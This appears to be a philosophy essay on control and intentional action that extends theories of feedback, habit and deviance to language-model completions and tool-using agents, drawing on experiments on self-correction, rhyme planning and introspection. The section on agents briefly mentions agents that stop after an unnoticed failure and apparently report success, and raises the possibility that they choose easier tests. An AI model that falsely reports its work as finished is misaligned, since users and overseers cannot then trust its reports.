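### Habits

Habits cause a different difficulty. A woman on her usual walk to the bus stop gets feedback in time, and it guides her legs over kerbs, but she is thinking about New Year's Eve. It isn't clear that the feedback returns to *her* in the way a condition on agency requires.

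*Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that IW, unlike most people, has to plan each movement and attend to it. Even sitting takes thought, and he stays in bed when he has a head cold because he cannot move if he cannot think. If action required this much attention, most people would act only a few times a day.

Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, defines habits as dispositions, acquired through repetition, to do certain things in certain situations. On her view, driving to work every morning is a habitual action, while driving as such only takes skill. She argues that intentions do not cause habitual actions. Her evidence is what such actions feel like, the slips people make, and the habits that persist against a person's wishes. She thinks the familiar situation triggers the disposition, and the disposition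 explains the action.

Felletti distinguishes habits from reflexes because agents can normally take control of what they do out of habit, and they formed the habit by doing something on purpose many times. She therefore calls habitual actions controlled but non-intentional, and leaves intentional action to the causal theory.

Slips are probably her best evidence. Suppose someone changed their password yesterday and types the old one this morning. Each keystroke is accurate, but the result is not what they meant to type. Their intention to log in evidently did not determine the characters. But it did lead them to start typing, and they would have stopped if they had decided to read the paper instead. So the slip shows that habit can determine the details of an intended action, as Mele's account of the woman mowing her lawn already allows. Showing that no intention was at work would take a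 further argument.

### Being ready to step in

Frankfurt's account handles habits easily. The woman walking to her bus could turn back at any moment, and the account requires only that she be ready to step in, like the driver coasting downhill. Di Nucci could say the same.

But this kind of readiness needs time. The coasting driver has the whole hill in which to brake, whereas nobody can change a saccade during the 40 milliseconds it lasts. The typist could have held back her keystroke, but that doesn't show that she guides it. A man who takes a sleeping pill could also have held back, and it doesn't follow that he guides himself into sleep. Placing the readiness before the movement also gives up Frankfurt's aim of finding the difference within the movement itself.

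One could also say that each brief movement is an action because it belongs to a longer action that the agent can correct. The typist guides the typing of a sentence, which lasts several seconds, and if she hits a wrong letter she goes back and deletes it. Eyes that land short of a word make a second, smaller jump.

But spasms can also occur within a longer action. Suppose the typist's finger twitches halfway through the sentence and happens to strike the next letter. She was guiding her typing of the sentence and would have deleted a wrong letter, but striking that key was not her action. Being part of a longer guided action therefore doesn't distinguish a keystroke she makes from a spasm. Some quick actions also don't belong to a longer one. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* begins with the difference between a wink and an eye twitch, and a single wink can be a complete action by itself.

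### Predicting instead of sensing

Many researchers think that the brain makes up for slow senses by prediction. On this view, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, and uses the copy and what it has learned about the body to estimate where the limb is. It then compares this estimate with the goal and adjusts the next command. The mechanism that makes the prediction is called an internal model. Because no signal has to travel to the hand and back, the cycle can run many times within a short movement. A widely held explanation of why saccades land so accurately relies on this kind of prediction.

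Let g be the distance to the target, p the distance that the model predicts the hand has covered, and x the distance it has really covered. Each command u is a fraction k of the distance that seems to remain:

u = k (g − p)

The model adds u to p. The arm adds b × u to x, where b is the share of each command that the muscles deliver. If b = 1, the prediction is exact. With a target 40 cm away and k = 0.5, the commands are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 cm, and so on, and both the prediction and the hand approach 40 cm. Suppose that tired muscles deliver only four fifths of each command, so that b = 0.8, and that the model has not learned this. The commands and the prediction are the same as before, but the hand reaches 16 cm, then 24, then 28, and comes to rest near 32. It is then about 8 cm short of the target, even though the internal error has shrunk to almost zero.

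This account fits the evidence well. It explains how a hand can bend towards a light that has moved even when its owner can neither see nor feel the hand. A prediction also needs a starting point, which may be why IW did so much better when he first brought his wrist to a position he knew. A prediction that is not checked against feedback becomes less accurate with every command, which may be what happened to GO in his 30 seconds.

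An internal prediction is not feedback if feedback means information about the effects of a command, because the model would have predicted the same 40 cm had somebody held the arm still. The loop runs inside the brain and receives no information from the hand. It does allow the brain to correct a movement when the goal changes, and it may help to explain what was missing in the climber's case. Nervous trembling does not come from a command to open the hand, so his brain would have no copy of such a command from which to predict that his fingers are about to open. But then the climber differs from the murderer because the murderer's brain commanded the movement in order to reach the goal. The loop makes that movement more precise but does not seem to be what makes it an action.

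A real feedback loop does exist on a longer timescale. Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018), in *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, tested IW and two other people who had lost their limb sense. Each gripped the handle of a robot arm, hidden from view, and moved it as fast and accurately as possible to a target 20 cm away, with a cursor showing where the hand was. For 75 reaches the robot pushed the hand sideways, harder the faster it moved. At half a metre per second the push was about 5 newtons, the weight of half a litre of water. On one reach in five, the robot confined the hand to a straight channel and measured how hard the person pressed against its wall. A person who pressed against the wall was compensating for the missing sideways push, and so must have expected it.

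All three corrected their errors from one reach to the next. Feedback from each movement changed the commands for the next one, as when a darts player sees her dart land low and aims a little higher. This kind of correction works even if the feedback arrives after the movement ends, and it probably explains how most people acquire their ballistic skills. It can't be a condition on each action, though, because a player who throws one dart and goes home has thrown it on purpose, even if she never uses what she learned.

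### What feedback is for

Feedback may matter only because it makes success less accidental, in which case anything else that does this would serve equally well. Kelley argues for this view on the ground that actions vary so much. A leopard guides its attack from start to finish, while a frog shooting its tongue at a fly does little more than aim and fire, and a theory of action should cover both.

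On Kelley's account, a movement is someone's action if she aims at it, its success is no accident, and her aim and facts about her own body or mind explain that success. Success can be non-accidental in two ways. It can persist when circumstances change, as with a basketball player who makes her free throws when she is tired, when the air is cold, and indoors or out. It can also follow changes in the person's aim. Another player can make free throws only in very particular conditions, but in those conditions she can drop the ball straight in, bank it off the backboard or bounce it off the front of the rim, as she chooses. Kelley thinks Frankfurt's mistake was to recognise only the first kind.

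The distinction fits IW, whose wrist movements followed his aims but would have been less reliable if something had changed without his knowledge. It also implies that an unskilled player who hits the bullseye by luck has a little control over hitting it, since he would have hit the floor if he had aimed there. Kelley accepts this and says that whether the hit counts as the player's action depends on how much control we require.

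Aguilar's appeal to reliable mechanisms in *Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability* (2012) does not depend on feedback either. Shepherd thinks that Aguilar is on the right track but that he considers only bodily movements and says too little about how reliability depends on circumstances. For example, an archer who is reliable on a still day may be unreliable in a gale.

Shepherd's own account, in his 2021 book, begins with what he calls a plan-state. This is any mental state that represents something as to be done, moves the agent towards doing it, and belongs to the agent rather than to some part of her, such as her visual system. Intentions qualify, and perhaps urges and some desires do too. An agent has a certain degree of control over carrying out a plan, in a certain set of circumstances, if and only if:

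- her rate of success across those circumstances, at whatever closeness of match to the plan we have chosen, equals that degree;
- the set is well selected, which requires at least that it be large enough for further cases not to change the rate much, and that it specify what stays the same and what varies;
- the plan plays a causal role in what she does in every one of them.

Having control is not yet using it, since a good player can hit the target by a fluke. So Shepherd adds a definition of non-deviant causation. What an agent does in carrying out a plan comes about non-deviantly if and only if:

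- (a) it matches the plan about as closely as is normal for her in circumstances like these;
- (b) it comes about by a causal path that, when taken, leads often enough to that degree of match in circumstances like these;
- (c) the plan is among its causes.

She exercises control to the degree that her behaviour matches her plan, provided that it comes about in this way.

Neither definition mentions feedback, so a saccade can satisfy both. Feedback matters under these definitions only because it affects the rate of success. Suppose a person reaches for a glass 100 times and somebody jogs her arm on 30 of those attempts. She succeeds 70 times if she cannot correct her movement, and 97 times if she can and recovers on 27 of the 30. Correction would make much less difference to a movement of 40 milliseconds, because there is hardly any time for something to go wrong.

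### A throw off the lamp

A darts player throws at a target in 100 similar circumstances. In 80 of them the dart flies in its usual arc and hits. In one it goes wide, glances off a lamp and drops into the target. In the other 19 it misses. Most people would say that she hit the target intentionally 80 times and by luck once, and Shepherd's definition should give that result.

All 81 hits satisfy clause (a), since she normally hits what she aims at and the dart that bounced off the lamp ended up in the same place as the others. They also satisfy clause (c), because she threw each dart to hit the target. The difference must therefore lie in clause (b). Suppose that five of the 100 darts strike the lamp, including the lucky one. Then 80 of the 95 darts that take the usual path hit the target, or 84 per cent, compared with one of the five that strike the lamp, or 20 per cent. If 84 per cent is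 often enough and 20 per cent is not, the lamp throw is deviant.

This line cannot be drawn at a fixed success rate, however. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds only 4 per cent of the time and whose hits and misses have the same kind of causal path. He says that neither is deviant and that the hits are just partly lucky. This is right about a beginner who throws as well as he can. But the beginner's path leads to the target much less often than the lamp does for the good player. Shepherd's verdict seems to depend on the path being the agent's usual one, but clause (b) as he states it concerns how often the path succeeds.

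The result also depends on how we describe the path. If only one dart in the 100 had struck the lamp, that path would have a success rate of 100 per cent. Shepherd can answer that one case is too few, and that we should imagine many throws that hit the lamp at slightly different angles. But if we describe the path as "off the lamp at exactly this angle and speed", every dart that takes it goes in. So we have to choose to include the lamp in the description and leave out the exact angle.

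Shepherd might add that the lamp was no part of her plan. On his account, plans contain steps as well as goals, so the dart's flight can be compared with the steps she planned. That helps if she planned a direct flight. If she only planned to aim, throw and hit, her plan doesn't specify the route, and Keil says that plans leave such things out. Shepherd also allows that strange routes can be non-deviant if they work regularly. A basketball player whose shots nearly always bounce around the rim and fall in is not scoring deviantly, and neither would a darts player who had mastered the lamp shot.

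In an earlier paper, Shepherd (2014) describes Becky, who tries to drop a basketball through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim and goes in off an odd bounce. Another comes closer to what she planned but bounces out. Shepherd denies that she had more control over the first shot, since the lucky bounce should not affect our judgment. By the same reasoning, the dart that fell in off the lamp shows no more control than the four that hit the lamp and missed.

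### Choosing by intention and attention

Wayne Wu's account looks promising for actions too quick to correct. On this account, an agent is in control when her intention directs her attention so as to link one target to one response. She has to choose among many possible targets and responses, which Wu calls the Many-Many Problem, and she usually does so without deliberating. A typist sees a screen, a keyboard and a cup of coffee, and she could press, push or pick up any of them. Her intention to type "s" gives weight to one key and her attention goes to it, so the choice is complete before her finger moves to press it.

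Wu counts a creature's response to a stimulus as essentially a reflex if the creature can respond in only one way. If a small dark thing moving past always makes the frog shoot out its tongue, and nothing else could have happened, then by Wu's standard its response is not an action. He and Kelley may therefore disagree about the frog.

Shepherd objects to the account's scope because agents and actions vary enormously, and a link between attention and intention that holds for people may not hold for every creature that acts. He also objects that the link can come about deviantly, and this objection applies to quick actions too. Suppose a man intends to click a button that will delete his life's work. The thought alarms him, the alarm fixes his eyes on the button, and his finger jabs at it. His intention has linked one target to one response through his attention, but he has not clicked the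 button intentionally. Wu can exclude this link only by explaining which links are "appropriate". If he says that any link that leads to what the agent intended is appropriate, the word doesn't exclude the deviant link, and his account implies that the man was in control.

Habits raise a further problem, which Shepherd does not discuss. The woman who types her old password links each finger to a key without hesitation, but those links come from repetition rather than her present intention. Wu could answer that her intention to log in triggered the whole routine. Shepherd can accommodate habits more easily, because his plan-states need not be intentions. But he still requires a mental state among the causes, so if Felletti is right that habits need no such state, habitual actions fail clause (c) however reliable they are.

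### Which circumstances count as similar

An agent's success rate depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. Michael Jordan scored 38 points while ill with flu in a game of the 1997 basketball finals. We could measure his control across games in which he is ill, games in which he is well, or all games. Shepherd thinks that each set can be useful, depending on what we want to know. An agent might score 0.8 on one set, 0.7 on another and 0.26 on a third, and on this view all three are facts about her, with no more basic figure behind them.

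This seems fine for the question of how much control a person has in general, but whether one particular movement was an accident ought to have a single answer. Shepherd illustrates the difficulty with Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. Tormund usually does badly when he is this anxious, because his attention scatters, but he usually does well when he is this well rested. Suppose he now succeeds in a way that is normal for him when rested and unusual when anxious. His success seems deviant compared with other occasions when he is equally anxious, and non-deviant compared with those when he is equally rested.

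Shepherd's solution is to start from the actual event, hold fixed everything relevant about it, in this case both the anxiety and the rest, and then work out how such a situation might have varied and how probable each variation is. He compares this to building a causal model of any complex system, and admits that it will often be hard and the result approximate.

The more we hold fixed, the more reliable the accidents look. Just before the climber's fingers slip, he has formed his intention, it has badly unnerved him, and the rope is heavy. If we hold all of that fixed, his grip gives way almost every time. His intention then regularly leads, through his nerves and fingers, to the result he intended, so by clause (b) he has let go non-deviantly. If we hold fixed only that he is a climber of ordinary temperament with that intention, he will often freeze or grip harder, and the loosening is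 correctly classed as deviant. Shepherd can insist that how strongly the intention unnerves him should vary. That sounds right, but mainly because we already know that the climber did not let go on purpose.

Kelley accepts something close to the unwelcome result. The climber would also have become nervous and dropped his partner in a range of similar circumstances, and he would not have done so without the intention. On Kelley's account, the climber therefore has a small degree of control, though perhaps too little to make the dropping an action. But he exercised that control only in forming the intention, not in what his fingers did afterwards.

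Bishop's sensitivity test separates the climber from the darts player better, by varying what each of them intends. If she had aimed a little to the left, the dart would have gone a little to the left, but if he had intended to let go with only his left hand, both hands would still have slipped. The test works for quick movements because the change of intention can come before the movement starts. But someone has to judge which other intentions count and how closely the movement must follow them.

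## A language model's single completion

A completion, like a dart throw, is an open loop with respect to the world. But a throw takes a fraction of a second, while a completion may run to thousands of words, and the model takes in each word before producing the next. The loop might therefore be closed with respect to the model's own text.

### How the text comes about

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score s_i, its probability is

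p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", which the person running the model can set. Suppose only three words could end a line of verse, and "light" scores 2, "day" 1 and "green" 0. With T = 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. With T = 0.5, they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely.

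An ordinary program around the model then draws one token at random with these probabilities. In the common variations listed in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), the program always takes the token with the highest score or draws only from a shortlist of likely ones. The program adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

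If the draw yields "green", the model computes the next scores from a text that contains "green". A brain moving a hand quickly may have to rely on a prediction of where the hand is, which can be wrong. The model doesn't need such a prediction, because it receives the word itself as feedback.

But the information concerns only the text. Suppose a user asks for a program that reads names from a certain file, and a colleague renames the file while the model is halfway through writing the program. The model writes the remaining lines just as it would have otherwise, and the program fails when the user runs it.

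Whether a model could correct its course during a single completion depends on the result in question. It could do so towards a rhyme or a valid proof, because these depend on the text, which the model has available as it writes. Whether a program runs depends partly on the text (a missing bracket will stop it) and partly on the user's computer. The model could not correct its course towards persuading the reader of a letter, because that depends on the reader, whose response it cannot observe during the completion.

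Even within the text, a model can correct itself only by writing more, because it cannot delete anything. A false rhyme in a couplet therefore stays there, but if the third line of a calculation is wrong, the model can say so, redo it and still reach the right answer. Reasoning models have the most room for this, because their developers train them to write out long working before they answer.

### A wrong step in the model's own text

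A model can have the text available without using it to correct anything. The perturbation test is easy to run here, because researchers can insert a mistake into the unfinished text and let the model continue.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 openly available non-reasoning models by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. One of the simplest problems might be 1 + 1, with 3 as the planted answer, while harder ones contained a faulty step in a longer piece of mathematics. If a model corrects the user's mistake, it has the knowledge to correct its own.

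Tsui's measure of the gap is

blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own text) / (success after the same error in the user's text)

If a model reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the user had made the error, but in only 28 of 100 when the error was in its own text, its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5 per cent.

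Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after an error in their own text, averaged over three sets of problems, and compares them with a reasoning version of the same model.

| Model | Unaided | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
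| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

"Wait" does not indicate where the mistake is, or even that there is one, so the models must already have been able to correct it and needed only a trigger. In Frankfurt's terms, the unaided models are able to intervene but not ready to. The researcher who adds "Wait" is like a passenger who says "Careful!" to a driver who isn't watching the road. All the texts behind these figures contained an error, so the figures don't show how often the same cue would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

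Tsui traces the gap to training. In the usual collections of example answers, the median example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might mark a correction, because people who write example answers leave out their false starts. Training one model further on 5,306 examples containing corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differs depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's answer. When he shifted this pattern towards the user's side in two small models, they corrected their own errors more often. He acknowledges that an error in the user's message also comes at a different point in the exchange, so the models might be responding to where the error is rather than who wrote it.

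*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead treats the blind spot as a mathematical property of how an error's influence passes from one generation step to the next. The two explanations may be compatible, since training could change how errors spread.

The 64.5 per cent figure does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in use. Tsui collected errors that models had made unprompted and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors to the models as a user's, they caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or they may have had it and still failed to use it.

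### Models that reason at length

Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they do slightly better with their own errors than with a user's. This seems favourable to the idea that they guide their text well, but Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable result in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They planted longer passages in the working of such models, including rambling without content, working for an unrelated or slightly altered question, and working that led to a wrong answer.

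The models recognised most of the unhelpful passages when asked about them. Larger models were almost perfect at spotting an unrelated question, though all were poor at spotting a wrong solution. When the same passages appeared in the models' own working, accuracy fell in every condition, by as much as 92 per cent of its original level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full-length working for an altered question, but even then the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

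Both papers tested reasoning models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) that DeepSeek had derived from its larger R1. Their results conflict partly because the blind spot measures how much less often a model succeeds after its own error than after a user's. On one of Tsui's problem sets, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time after its own error and 49.1 per cent after a user's, so its blind spot was almost zero even though it failed about half the time. The planted passages also differed in length. Tsui's errors were often a single wrong step, while Yang and colleagues could plant an entire line of thought, and a control system may correct small disturbances but not large ones.

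The most instructive failures came when the researchers planted working on an unrelated question, cut to a tenth of its length. The smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest, because the larger models were more likely to continue with the unrelated question. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that it continued in the planted direction in 28. In 29 of the 30, the model stopped at least once to re-examine its working, but it checked only the current steps and never noticed that they answered the wrong question. It was still correcting errors, but against a goal that the researchers had replaced.

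*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer even when a planted error has spoilt their written working. The model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down, or it may have reached the answer without using the faulty steps. Only the first would be guidance of the working, and we can't tell from a right answer alone which happened.

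These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover more often. The results still show that a completion is not entirely an open loop, because the model sometimes corrects errors in the text. Its success rate depends on its training, the size of the disturbance and even a single added word.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model that produces one token at a time may still have a use for an intention if it plans beyond the next word. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans many words ahead when it writes verse. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit", and also "habit", was already present at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

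The researchers then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the structure of the line as well as its last word. In 25 other poems they added activity for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

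Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning in 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They recorded the models' average internal activity at the end of first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and with another, such as "-ight". In most models, adding the difference between the two averages at a single token changed the rhyme of the second line about as reliably as the models normally rhyme. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

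To test whether the earlier words of a line lead up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word, then had the model fill in that word. It supplied a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text required a rhyme. Outside poetry, models also chose "a" or "an" to fit the noun they were going to answer with, and the choice shifted when the researchers changed the planned noun.

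These interventions amount to Bishop's sensitivity test, since the words change when the researchers change the plan. The plan also seems to keep influencing the line as the model writes it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier points in the text to the current one. These heads draw on the end of the first line at every word of the second, though they affect the choice of word only at certain points, mostly near the end. In four couplets, changing the activity of those two heads alone reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect.

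So the plan guides the line and, in a sense, sustains it. But the woman with the soup stops walking when she gives up her intention to serve it, whereas the model still writes a line without the plan, though a different one. Unlike the intention that kept the philosopher's hand shaking, the rhyme plan determines how the line goes but not whether the model writes one. Perhaps a representation of the user's request determines that, because the model normally stops on its own once the couplet is complete.

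Another difference from an intention is that "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. Intending involves having settled on something, so two rival endings active at once look more like wants, at least until the line takes a direction that fits only one of them.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) had already drawn a related contrast between people and models. On its account, a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and then finds the words. A model that draws words one at a time can arrive at "The best evidence that rutabagas are" using little more than grammar and general knowledge. The next few words may then commit the text to a writer with a definite opinion, so the apparent intention follows the words. The rhyme experiments show that a planned ending can also shape the words before it. But the plan itself depends on how the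 first line happened to end, which may have been a matter of chance.

### Beliefs that influence an answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for states that steer a model while it works towards an answer. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with misleading claims attached, such as that the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

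The researchers counted as a "belief" any internal representation of one of the candidate answers. They measured its strength by how often the model's internal activity, when decoded into words, named that candidate. When the text contained no misleading claim, Gemma's typical balance favoured the true answer by 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Mentioning the false candidate in passing, as in "New York is a city", lowered this only to 0.34, but asserting the false claim lowered it to −0.35, which favours the false answer. The measure therefore depends on what is asserted in a text as well as on the words it contains.

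Next they strengthened the losing candidate at intervals during the reasoning, up to the start of the answer. The gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This is a weaker result than a changed answer, because the gap can narrow without the answer changing.

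They also tested whether the models could report these states. A model saw 30 questions, each labelled from 1 to 3 according to the previously measured strength of one of its own beliefs. It then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 per cent, against 33 per cent for guessing. When the researchers planted a representation of the false answer, Gemma's reports of that belief's strength rose to match, which is hard to explain if Gemma was only picking up patterns in the wording.

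The experiments are interesting for the causal theory of action because a state that makes sense of an answer also helps to cause it. This is close to what Davidson originally required, although a representation of Paris is much less than a belief that Paris is the capital of France. It does not meet Mele's condition, because the only "action" in the experiments is the final answer, and nothing in them represents that answer as something to be done.

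### Words put into the model's mouth

If a completion had something like an intention behind it, we might expect a difference between words the model produced according to its plan and words someone else inserted. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this in several Claude models. A model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. The experimenter replaced its reply with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model typically replied that it was an accident.

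A model could give this reply just by rereading the exchange and judging "bread" to be an unlikely answer. To test this, Lindsey planted internal activity representing "bread" at the point where the model had been reading the sentence, before the inserted word. The text was the same, but the model now often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, nor did planting "bread" after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it.

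The reply depends partly on the model's internal state before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly, and many of the other models showed it more weakly. Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable" and stresses that the mechanism behind them could be shallow. He also found that this test responded best to changes in a different layer from two of his other self-report tests, which suggests several narrow mechanisms rather than a general capacity to introspect.

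The model uses a state from before the word as a standard for judging whether it meant the word, and providing such a standard is one thing an intention does. But the model checks only afterwards, when someone asks. The state did not prevent "bread" from appearing, and could not have, since the experimenter had overridden the model's output. The model is also easy to fool, as people were in Nielsen's experiment when they saw somebody else's hand.

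Lindsey's result seems to be in tension with the blind spot, since Tsui's models continued from planted errors without objection while Lindsey's often disowned planted words. But the two studies used different models, and only Lindsey asked the models about the planted text. A random word is also easier to recognise as foreign than a plausible arithmetic error.

### "Why Sampling Is Not Choosing"

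Keshet argues that none of this could amount to agency of the kind that matters for moral responsibility. His paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent who takes on commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Taking on commitments requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
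3. Having this kind of agency is what free will comes to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Models of the current type lack both requirements.
5. So they are not morally responsible for what they produce.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Keshet compares the model with a thermometer, whose reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, and a random draw then picks the next one. The same prompt may therefore yield different answers, but he thinks this variation is no more a choice than the roll of a die. The argument also applies to reasoning models, because the steps they write out come from the same process. He thinks a model that produces several solutions and picks the most frequent has not recognised any of them as better supported by reasons.

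He is right that the random draw is not a choice, but someone who thinks a model chooses need not locate the choice there. If the program always takes the token with the highest score, no randomness remains, and the rhyme plan still shapes the line. Similarly, a darts player's arm varies slightly from throw to throw, but we don't look for her choice of target in that variation.

The other support for the fourth step is weaker than it looks. Keshet describes training as predicting text that people have already written, without the model's own output or any repeated correction. But as Tsui notes, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. Keshet also writes that there is no perspective from which a model's outputs are "endorsed or disavowed". But Lindsey's models did disavow some of their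 outputs, and whether they did so depended on their own earlier states. Keshet could answer that "that was an accident" is one more output, and that unreliable disavowals are a poor basis for commitments. He points out that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, with nothing to reconcile the two.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, take the objection further. Keshet replies that two systems with the same inputs and outputs may still differ in whether their states mean anything to them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a state's causal role includes its effects on other states inside the system. The experiments with rhymes, beliefs and inserted words are all about such internal effects. They show that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to decide the question, though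 they don't show that these states mean anything to the model.

The best reply is that Keshet's argument is only about responsibility. A jumping spider guides its legs towards its prey, even though it takes on no commitments and nobody blames it for anything. Keshet could therefore be right about responsibility without settling whether a model guides its text.

### The completion and the dart

If a model leaves out a variable while writing a program, it can add a corrected version before the completion ends. After that, the program runs or fails on someone else's computer, and the model can no longer correct it, just as a darts player can't adjust her throw once she lets go.

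On Shepherd's account, the throw can be intentional even though no feedback arrives after release. A model that produced working programs for 95 out of 100 varied requests would have the kind of reliable causal path the account requires. If the model falls short of the player, the difference is that it lacks a plan that moves it to act. The planned rhyme represents how a line should end and shapes the words leading up to it. It is less clear whether the plan moves the model to write the line, because the model would write some line without it.

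The player also learns from where her dart lands, and after a miss she aims the next one differently. A model may have learned from its successes and failures in much the same way during training, but a single completion doesn't change it. If the program fails because the file has a different name, and the user sends the same prompt again, the model is as likely as before to write the same faulty line.

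## Agents that act with tools, check the result and correct

Unlike a model producing a single completion, a model in a tool loop can detect that someone has renamed a file its program reads, because the loop adds the error message to the text the model continues.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program that prints a list of customers in alphabetical order, and to fix the program if it fails. One cycle of acting, checking the result and correcting has the same parts as a hand reaching for a glass.

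| Part of the loop | Hand reaching for a glass | Agent with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To hold the glass | The user's request, which stays in the text |
| Command | Signals to the arm muscles | An instruction to run the program, which the scaffold carries out |
| Measured result | Sight and feel of the hand | An error message: there is no file called customers.txt |
| Comparison | The hand is 4 cm to the left of the glass | The model writes that the list has not appeared, perhaps because the file has another name |
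| Next command | Signals that move the hand to the right | An instruction to list the files in the folder |

On the next turn, the listing shows a file called clients.txt. The model changes the name in the program and runs it again, and the customers appear in order. The model then answers the user without issuing another command, and the scaffold ends the loop.

Unlike a thermostat, an AI agent has no component built to compare results with the goal. The comparison is whatever the model writes after reading an error message, and nothing forces it to look back at the request or take the message into account. If the scaffold shortens a long result, the model works from the shortened version, perhaps with no indication that anything was removed.

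The design goes back to ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. In ReAct, a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The agents that Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* still follow this pattern, with a limit of 20 steps. Current software for building agents adds ways of handling failure, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several. Google's software can retry a failed tool up to three times, with guidance on reflecting on the failure. OpenAI's turns a tool's crash into a message the model can read. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets its users add information after a failed command.

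Agents also check their work often. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, analysed 7,745 public records of agents repairing software and found that they ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. Averages for different combinations of agent and model ranged from 2 to almost 19. Tests late in a run passed more often than early ones, and for one agent the pass rate rose from 42 to 72 per cent. Successful correction would produce this pattern, but so would choosing easier tests towards the end.

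### What a loop can add

Suppose that a patch, meaning a change that is supposed to repair a program, works with probability 0.6. If it fails, the agent notices with probability 0.8 and tries again. The probability that an attempt fails and the agent notices is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the second attempt happens 32 per cent of the time and the third 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10 per cent, of the time. With three attempts, the probability of ending with a working patch is

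0.6 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.1024) = 0.85

Without a loop it would be 0.6, and if the agent noticed every failure it would be 0.94. In general, if p is the probability that an attempt works and q the probability that the agent notices a failure, then n attempts succeed with probability

p (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), where r = (1 − p) q

The other 15 per cent of runs fail in two ways. In about 11 per cent of runs, the agent misses a failure and stops, presumably reporting that the patch works. In about 3 per cent, it detects that the third attempt has failed. More attempts would help only in those 3 per cent. Even with no limit on attempts, the success rate would rise only to 0.6 / 0.68, or 88 per cent, because the agent does not retry after a failure it has missed.

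The calculation assumes that every attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the model can learn from the error message what to change, later attempts might work with probability 0.8, and the total would rise to 0.90. If the failed patch leads the model to repeat it with small changes, later attempts might work with probability 0.3, and the total would fall to 0.75. All three totals are above the 0.6 for a single attempt, so a loop can do better than a single attempt even when its second and third attempts are less likely to work than fresh ones.

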